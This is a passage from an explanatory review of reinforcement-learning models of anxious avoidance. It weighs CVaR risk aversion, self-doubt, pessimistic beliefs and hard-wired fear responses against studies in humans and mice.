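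In exposure therapy, patients deliberately enter situations they fear, which would supply the observations that avoidance prevents. Zorowitz and colleagues don't simulate this treatment, but they discuss why avoidance is hard to treat. Even if therapy corrects a patient's belief about coping, the values learned under the old belief may remain. By then, fear has spread to many situations, and the patient may need a lot of new experience to revise all of those values. They suggest that this could partly explain why anxiety often returns after treatment.

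### Four explanations of the same avoidance

Mahajan and Seymour ask whether an avoidant patient is pursuing a pathological objective or applying a "maladaptive heuristic to a normal objective". In the CVaR account the objective is pathological, whereas a hard-wired fear response is a maladaptive heuristic. Another possibility is that the patient has false beliefs about themselves or about the world. Mahajan and Seymour group the model of self-doubt with methods that change the objective, because the β rule changes what the agent calculates. Zorowitz and colleagues interpret the same formula as a false belief. The difference matters for treatment, since a therapist can offer evidence against a belief but not against a preference.

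If avoidance comes from a distorted objective, the person would be expected to stay cautious even when they know the odds, trust themselves to cope and have no later choices to make. Avoidance isn't a mistake by their own standard, although they might reject that standard if they saw what they lose by following it. More information about the dog wouldn't get the walker with α = 0.02 out of the house.

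If anxious avoidance comes from distorted beliefs about one's own control, caution should appear only when the outcome depends on later choices. Zorowitz and colleagues point out that anxious people should then flee early from slow predators, which leave time for further decisions, but not from fast ones, and that an earlier experiment found this. The balloon task could also test this explanation. If players had to fix the number of pumps in advance, doubts about their later choices would no longer matter, and the agent with β = 0.8 would choose five pumps instead of two.

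**Distorted beliefs about the world.** A person may avoid acting because they believe the world responds to their actions in hostile or unpredictable ways, or because they assume the worst about a situation they can't fully see. Zorowitz and colleagues describe both variants. Raymond and colleagues propose that such beliefs develop when biological differences alter how a person learns about threats, and frequent anxious states then teach the brain to expect a hostile environment. Unlike self-doubt, this kind of pessimism should affect people's estimates of events that nobody controls. Reliable information about the odds should reduce it if the person believes the information.

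This explanation is hard to distinguish from a distorted objective. At α = 0.05, the walker evaluates the field as if the dog were certain to appear, so a walker who really believed that would make the same choice. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* distinguishes the two explanations in principle, because risk aversion magnifies the effects of both bad luck and ignorance of the odds, while pessimistic beliefs affect only what the animal has yet to learn. However, its data on mice could not separate them.

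Bets might better distinguish people who expect the dog to appear from people who are risk-averse. Suppose someone staying at home can bet 1 point at even odds on whether the dog will appear. A person who is 90% sure it will appear should bet that it will, since they expect to gain 0.8 points. A CVaR agent with α = 0.05 should refuse to bet on either side, because it could lose either way.

A CVaR agent also gives no weight to an outcome it knows is impossible. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes an experiment in which people learned which actions led to reward tokens and which to punishment tokens. On some trials, they knew that the punishment tokens would have no effect. People who worried more found it harder to ignore those tokens. Extreme risk aversion alone doesn't predict this, although a habit of looking for threats would.

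**A normal objective with a hard-wired fear response.** Animals withdraw from some threats without having learned to, an automatic response that psychologists call Pavlovian. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* models fear as a separate Pavlovian system that competes with ordinary learning about rewards. The fear system has more influence when outcomes are hard to predict and less as they become familiar, which makes exploration safer with little loss of learning speed.

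Suppose an agent's ordinary learning system assigns 2 points to approaching something and 0 to withdrawing, while its fear system assigns −6 to approaching. If the fear system has a weight of 0.5, approaching scores 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, so the agent withdraws. It approaches once the weight falls below 0.25. If the weight stays at 0.5 after the danger has become familiar or disappeared, the agent keeps withdrawing even though it has learned that approaching is better. Mahajan and Seymour suggest that this might explain persistent avoidance in generalised anxiety and in chronic pain, where people may go on protecting an injury after it has healed.

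Unlike the others, this explanation allows a person's actions to conflict with their own judgement. They may say a situation is safe and worthwhile and still withdraw from it. They may also withdraw when doing so makes the harm more likely, as when a nervous driver brakes on a motorway. The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, implies for three tests.

| Explanation | A single gamble with known odds and a small chance of a large loss | Fixing all later choices in advance | Withdrawing clearly makes the harm more likely |
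|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme CVaR objective | refuses | still cautious | approaches |
| Doubt about one's own control | accepts | caution disappears | approaches |
| Pessimism about the world | accepts if they believe the odds | still cautious | approaches |
| Hard-wired fear response | accepts unless the gamble itself triggers fear | less cautious if the threat is not yet present | withdraws |

Real patients may not fit a single row. Mahajan and Seymour note that an injury can make an animal more risk-averse, more prone to dwelling on bad outcomes and more reliant on its fear responses at the same time. Someone whose fear response kept them at home for a year would get no evidence about the outside world during that time, so a test then might find mistaken beliefs that were not the original cause of the avoidance.

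## Tests of those models in people and mice

Researchers usually test a model of avoidance by fitting it to recorded choices. They find the parameter values that best predict what a person or animal did, then compare the model's fit with a simpler model's, subtracting a penalty for each extra parameter. The model that scores best describes the choices better than the others tested, but an untested model might do just as well.

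### Risk aversion in the two-step and balloon tasks

Gagne and Dayan fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 people in the two-step task, a standard laboratory test of planning. On each of 200 trials, the participant picks one of two pictures. Each picture leads to one pair of coloured squares 70% of the time and to another pair 30% of the time. The participant then picks a square and gets either a reward or nothing. Each square's chance of giving a reward drifts separately, so what a participant knows about a square goes out of date once they stop choosing it.

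The model assumes that a participant estimates the average reward from each square, tracks how uncertain that estimate is, and judges the square by its CVaR. Gagne and Dayan compared it with a risk-neutral version. The CVaR version fit 40.2% of participants better, or about 318 people, and many of these had an α below 0.2. The improvement over the whole sample was small. The average Bayesian information criterion, for which lower is better, was 368.8 for the CVaR version and 371.5 for the risk-neutral one. For a single person, a difference of that size would favour the CVaR version by about 4 to 1.

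Risk aversion is easy to mistake for habit in this task. In a simulation, Gagne and Dayan had agents choose option A for six trials and stopped rewarding it after the seventh. A risk-neutral agent switched to option B on trial 10, while risk-averse agents with an α of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 switched on trials 11, 12 and 13. They stayed with A longer because they knew less about B, which lowered B's CVaR. A researcher who assumed risk neutrality would attribute the delay to habit or slow learning. Allowing for risk aversion in the human data lowered Gagne and Dayan's estimates of habit and raised their estimates of learning speed. Habit still played some part, since removing it from the model worsened the fit.

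The resemblance also makes any one person's α uncertain. When Gagne and Dayan fitted the model to artificial choices generated from known values of α, the recovered values had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the true ones. A low α in this task may also reflect a dislike of unknown odds more than a fear of bad luck, because the model's uncertainty is about the reward probabilities themselves. The worst outcome on any trial was getting nothing, which is much milder than the disasters CVaR was meant to capture. The participants were healthy volunteers, so the study can't show whether anxious people have a lower α.

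A fitted α also depends on which form of CVaR the model uses. Mahajan and Seymour describe early results from Sui and colleagues, who modelled the balloon task with an agent that doesn't know when balloons tend to burst. For the same α, an agent that applied CVaR once was more cautious within a single balloon than one that reapplied it at every step.

A simplified calculation with known odds gives the same ordering. Suppose each pump earns 1 point and has a 2% chance of bursting the balloon. A risk-neutral player would pump 49 times. At α = 0.2, a player who applies CVaR once would plan 5 pumps, and a player who re-applies it at every pump would stop after 9. If someone stopped after 9 pumps, a researcher would estimate α at 0.2 with the re-applied model and about 0.32 with the model that applies CVaR once. The two-step task can't show which form people use, because Gagne and Dayan got equivalent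 results from all the forms they tried.

### Why the mouse data fit two explanations

*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, by Tingke Shen and Peter Dayan (2025), models the behavior of 26 mice that Akiti and colleagues filmed after adding an unfamiliar object to a familiar arena. Nothing in the arena could hurt the mice. All of them at first approached the object cautiously, with their tails behind them. Twelve brave mice later approached more confidently, with their tails exposed, and then visited less over time. Five intermediate mice also became confident but kept visiting at about the same rate. Nine timid mice never became confident.

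In the model, a mouse believes that a predator may detect it and that this risk rises the longer it stays near the object. Each uneventful visit lowers its estimate of the risk. Its curiosity about the object declines during visits and recovers slowly between them. Shen and Dayan found that timid mice had a lower α and a higher, more rigid initial estimate of the danger of long visits. Because these mice made only short visits, they gathered little evidence about long ones, and their curiosity faded before their fear subsided.

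For every mouse, though, a range of parameter values fitted about equally well. A low α with a low initial estimate of the danger predicted much the same behaviour as a higher α with a higher initial estimate.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a gloomy mouse is risk-neutral but starts out as if a predator had detected it on 4 of 20 visits. A risk-averse mouse starts out as if a predator had detected it on 1 of 20 visits, but its α is 0.25, so it multiplies the probability of a rare worst outcome by 4. The table shows the chance of detection each mouse in effect acts on.

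| Experience so far | Gloomy mouse, α = 1 | Risk-averse mouse, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4 × 5% = 20% |
| 20 uneventful visits | 10% | 4 × 2.5% = 10% |
| 80 uneventful visits | 4% | 4 × 1% = 4% |
| 20 uneventful visits, then one detection | 12% | 4 × 4.9% = 20% |
| Very many visits with a true risk of 1% | 1% | 4 × 1% = 4% |

The two mice behave identically as long as nothing happens, however long an experimenter watches them. They differ only after a predator appears or when they have learned a risk that never goes away. The real mice never met a predator, so the experiment produced only the kind of evidence shown in the first three rows. Shen and Dayan suggest that a well-chosen series of environments might reveal the difference.

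The fits do favour initial beliefs in one respect. Shen and Dayan could reproduce the whole range of behaviour equally well with α fixed at 1 by varying only the beliefs, but they could not do so by varying only α and giving every mouse the same beliefs. Some mice became confident but never made the longest visits. Lowering α in a mouse that does make them delays its confidence and eventually makes it timid, but never produces this intermediate behaviour. The comparison is a little unfair, because the beliefs have six parameters and risk aversion has one.

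Results from another group of mice give a reason to doubt that α measured a stable trait. These nine mice already knew the object and met it in a new setting. Eight behaved like brave mice, and their fitted α was higher on average than that of the brave mice facing an unfamiliar object. Knowing an object should change a mouse's beliefs about it, not its general attitude to risk. Shen and Dayan call the result surprising and say they can't verify whether α really differed.

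Akiti and colleagues had explained their data without planning, proposing that mice learn from experience how threatening the object is and differ in how threatening they initially take it to be. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that project to the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, the mice became bolder, which supports a threat-learning system. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data because the experimenters manipulated the proposed cause directly. But it doesn't rule out the planning model, since Shen and Dayan suggest that the same neurons might set a mouse's initial estimate of danger.

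### A bias towards holding back

Clinical evidence for a hard-wired fear response comes from an experiment in which holding back sometimes made a loss more likely. *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues, 2017) tested 58 healthy people and 43 unmedicated people with anxiety or depression. Participants learned by trial and error whether to respond to each of several symbols or do nothing. For some symbols the correct choice usually earned points, and for others it usually prevented a loss. In half the blocks, participants knew they might receive an electric shock at any time, whatever they did. The aim was to make them anxious about shocks, so they received only four in 480 trials.

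The model includes a bias that makes responding less attractive when a symbol has come to predict losses. Suppose responding to a symbol loses 0.2 points on average, doing nothing loses 0.8, and the symbol has an average value of −0.5. A bias of 1 lowers the score for responding to −0.7, which is still better than −0.8. A bias of 1.5 lowers it to −0.95, so the participant will more often do nothing, even though they have learned that responding loses less.

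This bias was the only one of the model's eight parameters that differed between the groups. It was higher in patients, significantly so under threat of shock (p = 0.006) but not in the safe blocks (p = 0.17). Threat also raised the bias more in patients than in healthy participants (p = 0.015), although the change was not significant within either group alone. One of eight parameters would often differ by chance, but Mkrtchian and colleagues had predicted a difference in this one.

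The simpler measures give less support. Patients were less accurate than healthy participants overall, but the gap was not especially large on trials where they had to overcome the bias. Mkrtchian and colleagues did find signs of the bias when they divided the trials into periods. The bias was not reliably related to self-reported anxiety, and 35 of the 43 patients met the criteria for major depression, so the result can't be tied to anxiety in particular.

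In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025), Pranav Mahajan and co-workers tested a fear response that fades with familiarity. They first used simulated agents on a grid that contained painful cells and a goal. They measured safety by the total pain each agent suffered over 1,000 runs, and learning efficiency by the total steps it took.

Giving the fear response a fixed weight of 0.5 reduced total pain but required more steps. At 0.9 the agent often failed to find the goal and did badly on both measures. An agent whose fear weakened as outcomes became more predictable was almost as safe as the agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its fear weight settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero because one move in ten still went astray at random. The researchers tuned the fading rule separately for each grid and claim only that some settings produce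 this combination of safety and speed. The main comparison used only three fixed weights (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), so a finer search might have found a better fixed weight.

In another maze, a small reward lay on one side and a reward ten times as large lay beyond a painful patch on the other. An agent without the fear response chose the two sides about equally often, because the pain almost cancelled the larger reward. The larger the fixed weight on the fear response, the less the agent learned about the route to the larger reward. In a maze with three routes of varying pain, a weight above 0.7 could increase both pain and the number of steps, because the agent spent so long searching the pain-free cells and occasionally slipped out of them.

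The same team then tested 28 healthy people in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish changed colour and the participant either touched it or pulled their hand back. Throughout the experiment, touching the jellyfish prevented a shock 80% of the time for one colour, and pulling back did so for another. For the first half of the trials, the other two colours led to a shock half the time whatever the participant did. They then began to follow the same rules as the first two. Participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with the 120 expected from guessing.

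A model with a fear response that fades fitted the choices and reaction times better than a model with a constant one. Adding a general tendency to touch the jellyfish improved the fit even more. The researchers found no significant effect of fear in the raw choices or reaction times, which they attribute to noisy measures. Outcomes only became more predictable during the experiment, so a fear response that wore off with practice might have fitted equally well. The experiment couldn't test whether the simulated gains in safety and speed occur in people, because it couldn't compare participants who had a fading fear response with participants who had a constant one.

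### Felt anxiety, symptoms and avoidant choices

Larger samples can show whether avoidance in a task is closely related to anxiety in daily life. Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023), in *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, had online participants choose between two options 200 times. One option earned coins more often but sometimes triggered a scream mixed with a high-pitched tone, while the other never triggered a sound. The odds changed gradually, and participants had to learn them from experience. They analysed data from about 370 people, then preregistered a plan and repeated the study with about 630 others.

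People who felt more anxious during the task chose the noisy option less often, and so earned fewer coins. This link was weak but replicated, with a rank correlation of −0.074 in the first sample and −0.075 in the second. Felt anxiety accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how often people avoided the noise.

People with more symptoms of anxiety or depression reported feeling more anxious during the task, but they didn't avoid the noise significantly more. In the first sample, people who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring unwillingness to experience unpleasant feelings chose the noisy option slightly less often (a correlation of −0.059). This result did not replicate in the larger second sample, where the correlation was −0.029, which chance could easily produce. Only 16% of the first sample and 20% of the second had clinically relevant anxiety, so the study may have included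 too few people with severe symptoms to detect a link between symptoms and avoidance.

Yamamori and colleagues explained the avoidance with a model that estimates how much weight each person gives to the scream and to the coins. More anxious people gave relatively more weight to the scream. But participants set the volume themselves, and this explanation was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how unpleasant each person found the scream. If the scream was worse for some people, they had good reason to avoid it, and their choices aren't evidence of a distorted objective or a mistaken belief.

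Anxious people may also learn faster from bad outcomes. Yamamori and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (Pike and Robinson, 2022) in which symptoms of anxiety and depression were associated with faster learning from punishment. Someone who estimates a 20% chance of punishment and is then punished would raise the estimate to 28% with a learning rate of 0.1, or to 60% with a rate of 0.5. If they then avoid the situation, the hot stove effect preserves the higher estimate.

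Yamamori and colleagues found the opposite pattern, that people who felt more anxious learned more slowly from punishment. They advise caution because the learning rate was very unstable when 57 participants repeated the task. The correlation between the two sessions was −0.45, whereas a stable trait would give a clearly positive one. The weight participants gave to the sound relative to the coins was more consistent.

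People can also look risk-averse because they learn faster from disappointments than from pleasant surprises. Mahajan and Seymour describe an experiment by Niv and colleagues in which people learned about options with the same average payoff but different amounts of variation. Those who avoided the variable options also learned faster from disappointments than from pleasant surprises. A person with a learning rate of 0.1 after pleasant surprises and 0.3 after disappointments would come to value the +3 or −2 gamble from the hot stove example at about −0.75 on average, instead of its true average of +0.5. More experience wouldn't correct the error. A researcher who fitted CVaR to this person's choices could find an α below 1, even if the person never gave special weight to the worst outcomes when choosing.

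A gamble with stated odds leaves nothing to learn, so it tests a person's objective more cleanly. In *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty*, Paul, Pedersen and Fuławka (2025) asked 100 online participants to make 120 choices between hypothetical painkillers with possible side effects. Participants read the odds for half the choices and learned them by drawing samples for the other half. They also filled in a questionnaire on intolerance of uncertainty, a trait common in several anxiety disorders.

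Participants generally gave side effects more weight than benefits and gave unlikely side effects more weight than their odds justified, as a CVaR agent would. Neither tendency was related to the questionnaire score. Paul and colleagues suggest that the choices may not have felt real enough, or that a community sample may not show processes specific to a disorder. The sample was also small. If the true correlation were 0.13, about the size of the link Yamamori and colleagues found for felt anxiety, a study of 100 people would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Paul and colleagues also mention two earlier studies in which risk aversion, but not loss aversion, was related to anxiety and worry.

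### Which explanation the evidence favours

The hard-wired fear response has the most direct support in patients. Mkrtchian and colleagues used trials in which doing nothing made a loss more likely, and a CVaR agent that had learned the odds would respond on those trials. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from a single study of 43 patients. A study with groups of that size can reliably detect only differences larger than about half a standard deviation. The clinical result also rests on a fitted parameter, not on a clear difference in raw choices.

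CVaR risk aversion can describe many people's choices, but these studies don't show that it causes anxious avoidance. In people, its effects resemble those of habit, a dislike of unknown odds, and unequal learning. In mice, pessimistic beliefs explain the same behaviour without risk aversion. The mouse evidence slightly favours pessimistic beliefs, but it can't exclude a mixture of the two.

None of these experiments tests the idea that anxious people doubt their own later choices. Yamamori and colleagues and Mkrtchian and colleagues used single choices with immediate outcomes, so participants had no later choice to doubt. Participants in the two-step task did have a later choice, but neither of the models that Gagne and Dayan compared allowed for doubt about it. No team used the same data to fit models of CVaR, pessimism about later choices and a fear response, so the separate successes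 of these models are weak evidence about which is right.

The stakes in all these tasks were also low. Participants risked losing small payments or receiving unpleasant noises or shocks they had agreed to. People might respond quite differently to an outcome that could ruin their lives, but researchers can't ethically expose them to one.

Gagne and Dayan suggest a task that could reveal more with small stakes. Participants would cross a grid like the lava one, and could buy insurance at the start against a slip. If the slip had a 5% chance and would lose 15 points, a risk-neutral person should pay up to 0.75 points for the insurance, and a person with an α of 0.2 up to 3.75. Someone who only doubts their own later choices, or who is pessimistic about the world but believes the stated odds, should pay no more than about 0.75.
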